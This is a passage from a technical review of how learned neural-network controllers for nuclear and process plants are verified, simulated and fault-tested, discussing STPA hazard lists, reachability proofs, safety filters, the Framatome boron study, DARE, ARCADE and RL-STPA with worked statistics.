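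Some unsafe actions can be ruled out without a plant model, because they depend only on the network's output for a given input. To rule out UCA-2, the tool only has to show that the network never outputs a dilution command for any input in which xenon is decaying and the offset lies towards the bottom. Showing that the axial offset stays within its band, and so that H-1 never occurs, requires a model of the network and plant in a closed loop.

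### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 can handle

The yearly VNN-COMP competition is the main comparison of tools that verify neural networks on their own. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place, and still describes verification as an open problem. The benchmarks include controllers and large image-recognition networks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which is a sensible ratio when people may rely on a "verified" result for safety.

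The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer runs the network with rounded numbers. Very close to a limit, the same input may break the property in one implementation and not in another. A plant owner could allow for this by proving the property for a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

The number of inputs that can vary matters more than the size of the network. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), Xie and Alanwar tested a digit classifier with six layers of 200 units and about 360,000 parameters, compared with 7,489 in the small controller described earlier. Their method proved that the classification stayed the same over the whole contrast range for 58 of 60 digits. But all the pixels changed together, so the proof covered only one direction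 of change, whereas a plant controller's inputs can vary in many combinations.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round of a yearly competition on verifying closed loops of network and plant. In 2025, five tools worked on 12 benchmarks. The plants are small. Xie and Alanwar used several of the competition's published problems, including a car's cruise control and TORA, a cart on a spring steadied by a rotating weight. Every method Xie and Alanwar tried completed the proof for the published TORA problem, which covers ten commands from the controller.

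To find where the methods differed, Xie and Alanwar enlarged the set of starting states. With one type of network, the older method stopped producing a proof at about 76 times the published width, and theirs at about 102 times. At 40 times the width, every method produced proofs covering more than 640 commands. They also built two small test systems that stayed safe in 50,000 simulated runs. Over 100 steps, the older method returned "unknown" for both and the new one returned "proven". Interval arithmetic returned "unknown" for every system in that comparison. An owner who gets "unknown" therefore can't tell whether the controller is unsafe or the method is too crude.

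Sensor errors make the sets even larger. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the controller's estimate of the plant state is off by no more than a fixed limit, and compute the worst case. One of their examples is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its three state variables are sideways position, distance along the taxiway and heading. The same method could cover a boron meter that reads up to 2% wrong. A stuck meter, as in UCA-4, can be wrong by any amount, so the engineers would need a much larger error limit, and the proof would probably fail.

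Even a crude model of the boron system would be harder to check than these. Water takes up to 15 minutes to act, so a model with one-minute steps needs 15 state variables to record the recent flow, in addition to those that describe the core. Xenon changes over hours, so the check would also have to cover many steps, with 1,440 in a single day. Engineers could avoid computing every step by finding a range of states that the system cannot leave, as in the tank, but such a range is harder to find when there are many variables.

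Neither Xie and Alanwar nor Lin and colleagues study a process plant. A proof for a learned controller on a realistic model of a whole reactor or chemical unit may have been published, but it would go well beyond their examples and would not be routine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability among the current challenges, along with the limited range of properties that engineers can express for networks. For reinforcement learning, it adds the difficulty of producing a correct and useful simplified model of the environment.

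### A safety monitor around the network

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and put a simpler monitor between it and the plant. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to such a design for aircraft. They planned a hypothetical flight test in which a network, trained by reinforcement learning, steers an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. The monitor keeps the two aircraft apart and inside the test range. A second monitor switches the experiment off if the aircraft leaves a limited range of speeds, angles and loads, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

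Their analysis covered the ground station, both aircraft and the parts inside the network-controlled one. They listed five kinds of loss, from injury to mission failure, and six hazards, such as flying too close to another aircraft. They also collected 14 sets of conditions that could lead to a hazard, such as loss of GPS, before working through the unsafe control actions and their causes.

The monitor works as a filter. At each moment it takes the network's command, u_des, and passes on the nearest command u that satisfies a set of safety constraints:

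minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i.

For the tank, the constraint would be x + 0.1 − u ≤ 0.65, or u ≥ x − 0.55. At a level of 0.6, the network sets the outflow to 0.2 and the filter changes nothing. If a retrained network set the outflow to zero at that level, the filter would raise it to 0.05. Engineers could prove the limit from the filter alone, so the proof would still hold after any retraining.

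A filter must act while a safe command still exists. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum distance but closing too fast to avoid a collision. In the boron system, a filter that waited until the axial offset reached its limit would also act too late, because water would already be on its way to the core.

Hobbs and colleagues wrote several requirements as formulas. Under one, the follower must stay behind the leader's tail by a set margin when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They call such rules soft constraints and meant to use them in training the network. The formulas are precise enough for a later proof, but the analysis came before development, so there was no finished network or filter to check against them. The plan also assumed that the pilots or ground crew would notice any unforeseen conditions, and a proof about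 the filter would not cover a failure to notice them.

### Errors in the plant model and properties nobody listed

The proof for the tank depends on the inflow. The next level is never higher than 0.5 plus the inflow, whatever the current level, so the tank stays within its limit of 0.65 for any inflow up to 0.15. Engineers who are unsure of the true inflow can prove the property for the whole range from 0 to 0.15.

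They can't do this for an effect they didn't think of. Suppose the outlet valve responds one step late, so that the outflow depends on the previous level. If the tank has been at 0.5, it goes to 0.6 and then to 0.7, over the limit. It then falls to 0.2 and climbs back to 0.7, and the cycle repeats every eight steps. This oscillation is much like the one missing from the boron table. The proof is correct for the original model, but that model omits the delay. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge a milder gap of this kind. Their proofs concern a model that moves in fixed time steps, and covering the real plant between the steps takes further calculation.

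Even when the model is right, the engineers can also fail to check a property that matters. In the original tank, without the delay, a level of 0.5 leads to 0.6, which leads back to 0.5. The valve therefore opens and closes at alternate steps for as long as the controller runs. The level never passes 0.65, so the proof holds, but the valve may wear out. The engineers would learn of this only if they had listed rapid cycling as a hazard or happened to look at a run.

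## Running learned controllers on plant simulators and digital twins

A rollout is one run of the controller and simulated plant together, from a chosen start to a chosen end. Rollouts can expose unsafe actions that the hazard analysis missed, but only if the simulator can represent the problem and the rollout starts from conditions that provoke it. For example, engineers who run the tank controller on a simulator and plot the valve position will see the rapid cycling, even if nobody listed it as a hazard.

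### What each kind of simulator can represent

A reduced model keeps a few equations for one part of the plant. Beja-Battais and colleagues used one to train and test their boron controllers at Framatome, a French reactor builder. Their model divides the core into six slices from top to bottom and tracks 22 quantities: iodine, xenon and power in each slice, two boron concentrations, the rod position and the heat content of the incoming coolant. It can show the axial offset leaving its band, which is hazard H-1 in the boron illustration, but not every cause of it. The networks in this study receive the true xenon concentrations as inputs, so the wrong xenon estimate behind UCA-1 cannot occur. Point kinetics, a still simpler type of model, treats the power of the whole core as a single number. It can't represent a difference in power between the top and bottom of the core, so tests on it can't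 show H-1.

Engineering simulators model the flow, heat and neutron physics of a plant's main systems in more detail. Engineers use them for design and safety analysis, and validate them for particular kinds of event by comparing their results with experiments. A good match for one kind of event may be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for another.

A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole plant and its control room. The American standard for these simulators, ANS-3.5, first appeared in 1979 to support operator training. Validation concentrates on whether the simulated plant responds to operators as the real one would. A simulator good enough for training may be inaccurate in states that training doesn't cover, and a learned controller could drive the plant into some of those states.

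"Digital twin" has several meanings. *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors* (Lin, 2022) traces the term from a digital record of a product in 2003, through NASA's detailed simulation of an individual vehicle in 2010, to a 2021 NRC definition that includes the physical system itself. The common idea is a computer model of a particular plant, or part of one, that engineers update to match its data. Some twins are themselves neural networks. Developers usually validate these by measuring prediction errors on data held back from training, which reveals little about the twin's accuracy in states outside that data. If developers fit the twin and the controller to the same records, both will lack training data for the same states.

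No published study appears to have used a full-scope simulator to check the unsafe control actions of a learned plant controller. One obstacle is that full-scope simulators generally run little faster than the plant. At real-time speed, a thousand 48-hour rollouts would take about five and a half years on one simulator. The Framatome model completes a 48-hour rollout in about 20 seconds, so a thousand would take under six hours.

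Checking a list of unsafe actions takes much less time than searching for ones it omits. Testing four unsafe actions from ten starting states each, at 12 hours per rollout, would occupy a full-scope simulator for 20 days. Simulator speed can therefore explain why nobody has run a large search, but not really why nobody has tested a list.

### A Korean hazard analysis and its simulator

One study had both an STPA of a learned controller and a plant simulator. *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System* (Kwon, Kim and Koo, 2020) analysed a system that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute was developing to start up and shut down a pressurised water reactor. A rule-based program follows the operating procedures. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier measurements, takes over where operators rely on experience. The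 network's task is to form a steam bubble in the pressuriser, the tank that controls coolant pressure.

The project used a compact nuclear simulator, which models a reactor with three coolant loops, to supply data and develop the control system. Kwon and colleagues do not report any simulated run that tested an unsafe control action.

Their list would have been hard to test anyway. One of their five hazards is "AI software failure", and they derive unsafe control actions only for that one. STPA would treat a software failure as a possible cause, like the broken boron meter, rather than a hazard. The entries derived from it include errors in the training data and insufficient testing. Both could well cause trouble, but neither specifies a command or a plant state, so a tester wouldn't know what state to start the simulator in or which command to look for. An entry such as "the network keeps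 the pressuriser heaters on after the pressure has passed its limit" would specify both. The closest published entry is a failure to switch from automatic to manual operation.

### The Framatome study

Beja-Battais and colleagues worked without a hazard analysis but ran far more rollouts. Their networks imitate a conventional optimiser. At each one-minute step, the optimiser plans the next 30 minutes by choosing three flows of borated or fresh water, one for each ten-minute block. The goal is to keep the axial offset close to its reference and never more than 5 points away. The optimiser needs about six minutes of computing for a 48-hour rollout, and a network could save most of that time.

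The researchers collected about 80,000 examples of the optimiser's decisions from 260 rollouts of 48 hours each. A random generator produced realistic demand, low at night and high in the morning and evening. A network's small errors in imitating the optimiser can take the plant into states that the optimiser never reaches, so the examples don't cover them. To cover some of these states, the researchers used a procedure called DAgger. They let each network control the simulated plant, recorded what the optimiser would have done in the states the plant reached, and added 100 such rollouts to the training data.

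The study compared four networks. Two combine all the inputs in one shared encoding, with 64 or 128 units. The other two first encode the slow quantities (such as xenon), the fast ones (such as power) and the demand schedule separately, and one of these is also trained with a penalty that discourages its internal signals from duplicating each other. Each network was tested on 1,000 new 48-hour rollouts, and a rollout counted as within limits only if the axial offset stayed in its band throughout.

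| Controller | Average deviation from the optimiser's commands | Within limits, network alone | Within limits, network supplies the optimiser's starting guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoding, 64 units | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Shared encoding, 128 units | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate encodings | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Separate encodings with penalty | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Optimiser alone | 0 | 100% | n/a |

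The network with the penalty was the most accurate at following the optimiser, and on average it also kept the axial offset marginally closer to its reference. But it left the band in 47 rollouts, against 22 for the version without the penalty. Beja-Battais and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a controller respects its limits. Most of their evidence is this one reversal, since the other three networks rank in the same order on accuracy and on staying within the band. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance in the test rollouts, but it could be due to chance in training. The published figures show the spread across test rollouts but not across repeated training, and the same group saw behaviour change with the random starting point in its other study.

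The conclusion is still plausible, because a rollout fails if the offset leaves its band even once in 48 hours. Suppose a controller sets the flow every ten minutes, or 288 times per rollout. Network A is wrong by 0.1 kg/s every time. Network B is wrong by 0.05 kg/s 287 times and by 10 kg/s once. B has the lower average error, about 0.085 kg/s, but its one large error can send six tonnes of unwanted fresh water towards the core.

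A controller can also succeed when its commands are inaccurate. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* describes a small language model that writes commands for two banks of control rods in a simulated reactor. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the share of all rollouts that ended within 5% of the target power rose from 36.9% to 97.4%. But in cases where only the first bank should move, the average error in its position stayed at 26 to 27 steps, out of a range of 180. Different rod movements can produce the same power, so a command can differ from the recorded one and still work.

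Ibrahim and Lim (2025) use pass/fail criteria instead of averages in their assurance framework for nuclear controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One criterion is that the total time in unsafe states must be zero.

Beja-Battais and colleagues show one failed rollout in detail. About 15 hours in, power has been rising when a last-minute change requires it to fall quickly. The axial offset then drops below −5%. UCA-3 in the boron illustration describes the same situation, although the researchers don't identify which command was at fault. They report that most violations were relatively small, but they don't give the size of the largest.

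An analyst with access to the failed rollouts could compare each one with a list of unsafe actions. A random generator produced the conditions without using such a list, so a failure that matched no entry would be direct evidence that the list was incomplete. The comparison would still cover only ordinary variations in demand, because the same generator produced the training and test conditions.

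In the last column of the table, the network only gives the optimiser a starting guess, which the optimiser improves and checks against the limits before issuing a command. This brought three of the four networks up to 1,000 successful rollouts and cut the computing time by about 15%. Four rollouts still failed with the 128-unit network, although the optimiser on its own had no failures. Beja-Battais and colleagues don't explain these failures, but the optimiser stops after at most 30 rounds of improvement, so a poor guess may have left it without an acceptable answer. A hazard analysis of the combined system would need an entry for this possible failure.

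The optimiser also benefits from predicting the reactor's behaviour with the same equations that the simulator uses. Its predictions would be less accurate in a real reactor, so even the 100% in the bottom row might not hold.

### What a perfect score proves

A thousand rollouts without a failure do not show that the probability of failure is zero. Suppose each rollout fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n rollouts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

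(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 rollouts of 48 hours each all stay within the plant's band, the upper limit on the probability of leaving it in one rollout is 0.3%. If the probability were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. A year contains about 183 periods of 48 hours, so a plant at that limit would leave its band roughly once every two years.

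Engineers would need about 55,000 failure-free rollouts, or 300 simulated years, to bring the limit down to one failure in a century. At just under five minutes each, these would take about six months on one processor core, but engineers could split the work across many cores. They could not add up the three perfect scores in the table to get a larger total, because all three combinations used the same test set and the same optimiser.

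The limit also applies only to the conditions sampled in the rollouts. The language model for control rods ended within 10% of the target power in all 2,000 rollouts, so its limit is 0.15%. But every rollout began with the rod banks in the same two positions. The simulator took one command and returned the final power, so the model received no feedback during the manoeuvre and the score did not include power levels along the way. For changes of less than 10%, leaving the rods alone would usually have counted as a success.

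The miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. Under the stricter 5% criterion, the language model succeeded in all the medium and large power changes but in only 86% of the small ones. At a plant that mostly makes small adjustments, the miss rate would therefore be far higher than the overall 2.6%. Rollouts in which the boron meter never sticks don't lower the limit for a stuck meter, however many are run, so engineers have to add such faults deliberately.

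### NAMAC: one simulator for training and testing

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) advises reactor operators, who make the decisions. An American group of universities, companies and national laboratories developed it, using EBR-II as the example plant. EBR-II was an experimental sodium-cooled reactor that closed in 1994, so a model built with the engineering code GOTHIC takes its place.

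Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, studied accidents in which one of the reactor's two main sodium pumps loses torque. NAMAC recommends how to speed up the other. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network estimates the peak fuel temperature, which is hard to measure directly, from sodium temperatures.
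2. A formula generates possible commands for the healthy pump.
3. A second network predicts the fuel temperature and reactor power that would follow from each command.
4. NAMAC scores the predictions for fuel temperature, steady power and wear on the pump, and recommends the command with the best score.
5. A discrepancy checker later compares the predictions with what happened, and calls for a shutdown if they differ by more than 10%.

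In one demonstration, NAMAC found 245 workable commands among 300. It recommended raising the healthy pump's torque from its normal 637 N·m to 716 N·m, starting 68 seconds into the simulation. The predictions were within 1% of the simulated result.

Lin and colleagues then tried 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. On average, 96% of the cases met the accuracy requirement for the predicted effects, but only 67% met the requirement for the scores that rank the commands. Errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque, or lost it faster than 5% per second. With so little torque, the pump can stick and sodium can flow backwards through it. In three of the cases with a total and very fast loss, the error in fuel temperature exceeded the checker's 10% limit. An analyst could use these tests to write a list of unsafe actions, since they show when the advice becomes unreliable,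 although the tests did not start from such a list.

The same GOTHIC model generated the training data and simulated the reactor in the tests. Lin and colleagues chose this to avoid inconsistency, but the tests therefore could not reveal an error in GOTHIC. The networks would learn the error, and their predictions would still match the simulated reactor's behavior.

Engineers had compared the GOTHIC model with two real tests at EBR-II, in 1984 and 1986. Lin describes both as complete losses of flow with the main pumps tripped. NAMAC instead deals with a healthy pump working against a failing one. The comparison supports the model in general, but it may not cover the reverse flow that caused the largest errors.

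The discrepancy checker has a related weakness, because it gets the reactor power from sensors but its "actual" fuel temperature from the first neural network. If the training data were wrong about fuel temperature, both networks could be wrong in the same direction, and the difference between them might stay small.

Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024), in *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, made the checker stricter. If the first network's training data do not cover the reactor's current state, the checker treats the discrepancy as too large and calls for a shutdown. This is cautious, but Kwon and colleagues count a reactor shutdown as a hazard because the plant stops generating power. How often the rule would shut down a reactor depends on where the engineers draw the boundary of the data.

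### DARE: rejecting predictions far from the training data

The boron analysts needed a rule for when a new plant state is close enough to a recorded one. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, offer one in a report from Idaho National Laboratory. Their method, Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), scores each prediction by its similarity to nearby training examples. If a new point differs from a training example by an amount d in one quantity and matches it in the others, the default formula reduces to

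similarity = 0.2^(2d/ℓ).

Here ℓ is the interpolation length, which engineers choose for each quantity. In the tests, DARE averaged the similarity over three training examples and accepted a prediction if the average was at least 0.5. Suppose all three examples differ from the new point by 4 °C. With ℓ = 20 °C, the similarity is 0.2^0.4 = 0.53, and DARE accepts the prediction. With ℓ = 5 °C, it is 0.2^1.6 = 0.08, and DARE rejects it.

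DARE compares both the inputs and the prediction with the training data. For instance, a flow of 350 kg/s and a sodium temperature of 520 °C are well within the training data, but no training example near them has a fuel temperature of 690 °C. If the network predicts 690 °C from those inputs, DARE rejects the prediction.

Shorthill and colleagues applied DARE to a NAMAC network that estimates fuel temperature from the total flow and the sodium temperature above the core. The network had learned from 125 simulated pump failures. They tested it on three sets of 255 more: one similar to the training data, one with hotter fuel and one with cooler fuel. Each failure lasted 200 seconds, with ten predictions per second, so each set contained 510,000 predictions. A prediction within 10 °C of the simulated temperature counted as correct. These are the results with interpolation lengths of 20 kg/s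 and 20 °C:

| Test set | Wrong predictions by the network | Wrong predictions that DARE accepted | Correct predictions that DARE rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | About 80,000 | 0 | 10.8% |
| Hotter | 108,590 | 0 | 59.9% |
| Cooler | 121,195 | 0 | 46.0% |

For the hotter set, Shorthill and colleagues give 68.4% in the last column. They appear to have counted every rejected prediction as correct, although 108,590 predictions in this set were wrong in their results without DARE. Subtracting these from both the rejections and the total leaves 240,333 rejections out of 401,410 correct predictions, or 59.9%.

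Results for single pump failures varied more. In one failure from the hotter set, DARE rejected 92.3% of the correct predictions, and 98.0% with interpolation lengths of 5 kg/s and 5 °C. In one from the similar set, it rejected 9.8% and 31.5%, respectively. DARE therefore rejected the largest share of correct predictions in the accidents with the hottest fuel, where operators would most want advice. If a plant combined DARE with the shutdown rule of Wang and colleagues, most of these accidents would probably end in a shutdown. That may be the right response, but the advisory system would then give operators little advice.

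The zeros in the table should be interpreted as cautiously as a perfect score in rollouts. It is more reasonable to count each pump failure as one trial than each prediction, because predictions a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of 3/255, or about 1.2%, on the share of pump failures in each set in which DARE would accept at least one wrong prediction. Counting all 1.53 million predictions as separate trials would give a limit of about two in a million.

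The zeros also depend on the interpolation lengths. Shorthill and colleagues optimised the lengths so that DARE accepted no wrong predictions on the training data and rejected as few correct ones as possible. With these lengths, it accepted about 500 wrong predictions in the similar test set, although their table gives the share as 2%, which would be about 8,000. They advise engineers to choose the lengths by judgement and leave a margin.

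DARE would be harder to apply to the boron controller. The NAMAC network has two inputs, while the Framatome networks have 52. With 52 inputs, a new state is much less likely to be close to a recorded one in all of them. Shorthill and colleagues leave large numbers of inputs to future work. DARE also assumes that a network's output depends only on its present inputs, so it can't be used on the recurrent networks in the later version of NAMAC and in the Korean start-up system.

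### From the simulator to a real machine

Fusion researchers have already moved learned controllers from simulators to real tokamaks, machines that hold hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Tokamaks are research devices, not process plants, but moving a controller from simulator to machine raises similar problems in both.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) explicitly assumes that its simulator is verified. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) varies the simulated conditions during training, starting each rollout with different plasma temperatures, impurity levels and coil currents. It treats the range of this variation as the range in which the controller is robust, and reports that control was less precise outside it. An analyst could use a stated range like this as a variable in a context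 table.

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) covers both simulation and operation. The researchers first compared a learned controller with two conventional ones on the same simulated plant. They then let it control the vertical position of the plasma in more than ten discharges, as single operating pulses of the machine are called, and report stable control over multiple discharges. Even ten out of ten would leave an upper limit of 26% on the probability of failure. (This comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials.)

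The EXL-50U team added an integral term outside the network to make up for differences between the model and the machine. Like the Ki term in a PID loop, it builds up a correction for as long as an error persists. For a hazard analysis, this term is a new part of the controller with its own unsafe actions, which rollouts of the network alone would not show. If a valve or power supply is already at its limit, an integral term can keep building up a correction that has no effect, and then push the plant too far in the other direction once the error reverses.

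## Fault injection and perturbation tests

Engineers can use fault injection to find out what a learned controller does when, for example, the boron meter sticks. They deliberately add sensor, actuator, timing or command faults and observe what happens. Perturbation tests use milder disturbances, such as noise on a sensor. The conclusions engineers can draw from either test depend on where in the loss scenario they intervene.

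### Forcing a command or disturbing the controller

In the loss scenario for UCA-4, the boron meter sticks, the network keeps commanding dilution, and the axial offset leaves its band. Engineers can test the two causal links separately.

In a forced-command test, testers override the network and send the unsafe command themselves. They might continue full dilution for 20 minutes longer than the core needs, which adds 12 tonnes of fresh water, and watch the axial offset. The test shows whether the command leads to the hazard, but not whether the network would ever issue that command. Because the network takes no part, the result stays valid after retraining.

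In a disturbance test, engineers leave the network in control and freeze the meter's reading to test the link from the cause to the command. If the network keeps diluting for too long, the loss scenario is realistic, even if the axial offset stays within its band in that run. Engineers have to repeat the test after each retraining.

| Unsafe action | Forced-command test | Disturbance test |
|---|---|---|
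| UCA-1, no dilution as xenon builds up | Block dilution for several hours after a power reduction | Restart the xenon estimate from its steady-state value |
| UCA-2, dilution as xenon decays | Command dilution after a power increase | None during a run, because the cause lies in the training records |
| UCA-3, late switch to boration | Delay the switch by ten minutes | Reverse the demand schedule at short notice |
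| UCA-4, dilution for too long | Continue dilution for 20 extra minutes | Freeze the boron meter |

For UCA-2, engineers could train a second network on records with deliberately mixed signs and see whether it dilutes at the wrong time. If it does, that would show that mixed signs can cause the unsafe action, but not that the network in service has the defect.

### Two forced commands on a simulated reactor

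Sandia National Laboratories developed its forced-command tests for cybersecurity. The tests concern conventional controls, but a valve that opens at the wrong time has the same effect on the plant whether an attacker or a badly trained network opened it.

Maccarone, Hahn and Rowland (2023), in *Using the Information Harm Triangle to Model Sequences of Unsafe Control Actions*, took two unsafe control actions from an STPA and induced them in Asherah, a simulated pressurised water reactor. The first was slowing a reactor coolant pump when the plant doesn't need it slowed. They fed the pump's PID loop a value of 11,000 kg/s when the desired flow was 8,800 kg/s, and the loop reduced the flow. The second was freezing a steam valve during a transient.

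| Forced action | Final steam generator pressure (normally 6.4 MPa) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the pump | 0 MPa | 1,360 s |
| Freeze the valve | 5.6 MPa | 267 s |
| Both at once | 0 MPa | 1,412 s |
| Slow the pump, freeze the valve 900 s later | 0 MPa | 1,360 s from the first action |

In the run with the delayed valve action, that action seems to have added almost nothing to the effect of slowing the pump. Maccarone and colleagues point out that the pressure fell much faster after the delayed action than when both actions began together, at an average of 0.012 MPa per second against 0.0046. But this compares the end of one run with the whole of another. Slowing the pump alone took 1,360 seconds, the same as the run with the delayed valve action, and the two runs were identical for the first 900 seconds. The pressure must therefore have fallen just as fast, on average, over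 the last 460 seconds without the valve action.

### ARCADE

Sandia has since automated such tests in the Advanced Reactor Cyber Analysis and Development Environment (ARCADE). Hahn, Beauchaine and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway*, describe the procedure and a pilot on Asherah:

1. Engineers enter the lowest and highest position of every actuator, along with the limits that the plant must not cross.
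2. Starting from steady operation, ARCADE forces each actuator to each extreme in a separate run.
3. It records every run that crosses a limit, and leaves those commands out of later rounds.
4. It combines the remaining commands in pairs and looks for pairs that cross a limit.
5. It continues with longer combinations up to a length that the engineers choose.

The pilot covered 35 actuators and eight limits. The limits were on the coolant's average temperature, its temperature rise across the reactor, and the level and pressure in each of two steam generators and in the condenser. Of the 70 single commands, 17 crossed a limit. The other 53 make 1,378 pairs, and excluding the 20 that would send one actuator in both directions at once leaves 1,358. Of these, 493 crossed a limit, although neither command had done so alone. Running the pairs took about 48 hours on a 32-core server.

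The 493 pairs matter for a context table because analysts use it to assess one command at a time. A command can look harmless in every row if the context omits the other controllers' actions. In the boron illustration, the learned controller and the rod controller act on the same core, so the table would need the rod controller's commands as a variable.

Longer combinations quickly become too numerous to simulate. Hahn (2026), in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*, gives the example of 100 possible commands, which form 75,287,520 combinations of five. At the pilot's rate these would take about 300 years. ARCADE therefore predicts the effect of a combination by adding up the separate effects:

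predicted value = normal value + change due to A + change due to B.

ARCADE then simulates only the combinations whose predicted value crosses a limit. The prediction can miss commands that worsen each other's effects. Suppose the average coolant temperature is normally 570 K and its limit is 580 K. If command A adds 4 K and command B adds 5 K, the prediction is 579 K and ARCADE skips the pair. But if A also disables the cooling that kept B's effect small, the true value could be well above 580 K.

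Leaving out commands that have already crossed a limit can also hide more serious outcomes. If a command crosses only the condenser limit, ARCADE never tries it with a second command that might turn a condenser problem into core damage. This may be acceptable when the aim is to find the easiest attacks, but a hazard analysis has to distinguish condenser problems from core damage.

Some of the simulated states are also doubtful. In one pair, involving a pump and the turbine bypass valve, the average coolant temperature reached 680 K (407 °C). Water can't be liquid above 374 °C at any pressure, so the model was probably far outside the conditions its developers had tuned it for. The real plant might still cross the 580 K limit, but the simulation is weak evidence of what would happen after that.

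### What remained to be done on ARCADE

The pilot tested only the "given" type of unsafe action, at the two extremes of each actuator, from steady operation, and in combinations of no more than two. Hahn and colleagues therefore overstate its coverage when they describe it as a complete list of Asherah's accident scenarios within the simulated time. All four unsafe actions in the boron illustration depend on changing xenon or a change in demand, so none of them occurs in steady operation.

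A run can also end too soon to show the effects of an injected fault. A sample input file forces the command at 605 seconds and ends the run at 900, which leaves 295 seconds. In the earlier test with the slowed pump, the steam generator pressure had fallen by less than 1 MPa after 900 seconds, so stopping after 295 would have shown very little. Boron takes at least five minutes to have any effect, so the run would miss that too. Hahn and colleagues give an hour as a typical run, which is long enough for boron but not for xenon.

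They also call the method "probabilistically complete", meaning that later rounds keep some chance of trying every possible command and timing, so an unlimited search would eventually find every accident. This guarantee doesn't establish how many accidents remain unfound after 1,428 runs. They plan to validate ARCADE by comparing it with an exhaustive search of all combinations up to a given length, on models of several advanced reactors. The comparison would measure what the shortcuts miss, but it would not reveal a missing plant limit or an error in the simulator, because both searches would share them.

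By May 2026, according to Hahn, ARCADE could also activate the "withheld" type. Mistimed commands, commands of the wrong duration and validation of the search's completeness were still future work. Timing is hard to automate. To simulate a command that comes too late, ARCADE has to replay the normal signal with a delay, which leaves a gap to fill at the start. To simulate one that stops too soon, it needs a rule for when a continuously moving valve counts as "on". Engineers also plan to inject oscillating commands eventually, which could expose the back-and-forth between boration and dilution that the boron table missed.

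A single command to open the pressuriser's relief valve could harm the plant simulated in Asherah, so Hahn's team put a rupture disc, which bursts only at high pressure, in line with the valve. When they repeated the test, opening the valve no longer caused harm, and the valve could still release pressure in a real emergency. Hahn acknowledges that the change might not meet a plant's operating needs and that Asherah is not a qualified plant simulator.

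### RL-STPA: disturbing a learned drone controller

A disturbance test needs the learned controller itself. RL-STPA, the method of Senczyszyn and colleagues, builds such tests into a hazard analysis. They demonstrated it on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, not on a plant. The method has six main steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards as in ordinary STPA. One hazard was flying within 0.25 m of an obstacle.
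2. Divide the mission into phases instead of drawing the inside of the controller. The phases were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.
3. Train the network on the whole mission, then test it on each phase separately.
4. List unsafe control actions for each phase, such as avoiding an obstacle too late or not strongly enough.
5. Disturb the sensors, actuators and surroundings, and examine the flight paths to find out why unsafe actions occur.
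6. Set operating limits, change the training to address the weaknesses, and repeat from step 2.

The tests proposed for step 5 introduce sensor noise, blocked views, delays of up to five frames, slow or noisy actuators, fog and wind. The published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees, with 20 runs for each condition.

| Wind speed past a single tree | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
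| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drop from 19 successes at 4.5 m/s to 11 at 9 m/s is probably real. The difference between 9 and 18 m/s is only three runs and could easily be due to chance. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the zero-failure formula used for rollouts gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, at 95% confidence. At 4.5 m/s, with one failure in 20 runs, the limit is about 22%. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, in conditions close to those it was trained in.

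The success rate also doesn't capture the hazard defined in the study. Even in still air, where every run succeeded, the drone came within 0.25 m of the tree, which put it in the hazardous state although it didn't crash. A plant test would have the same flaw if it counted only damaged fuel and ignored an axial offset outside its band.

Wind makes the failures harder to diagnose because it pushes the drone as well as testing the network. If the drone's 15 m/s speed limit applies to airspeed, no controller could have held it in place in an 18 m/s wind, so some of those failures may not involve an unsafe command. Engineers could check by having a second controller fly the drone from the same starting point. For boron, they could compare the network with the conventional optimiser after the same fault.

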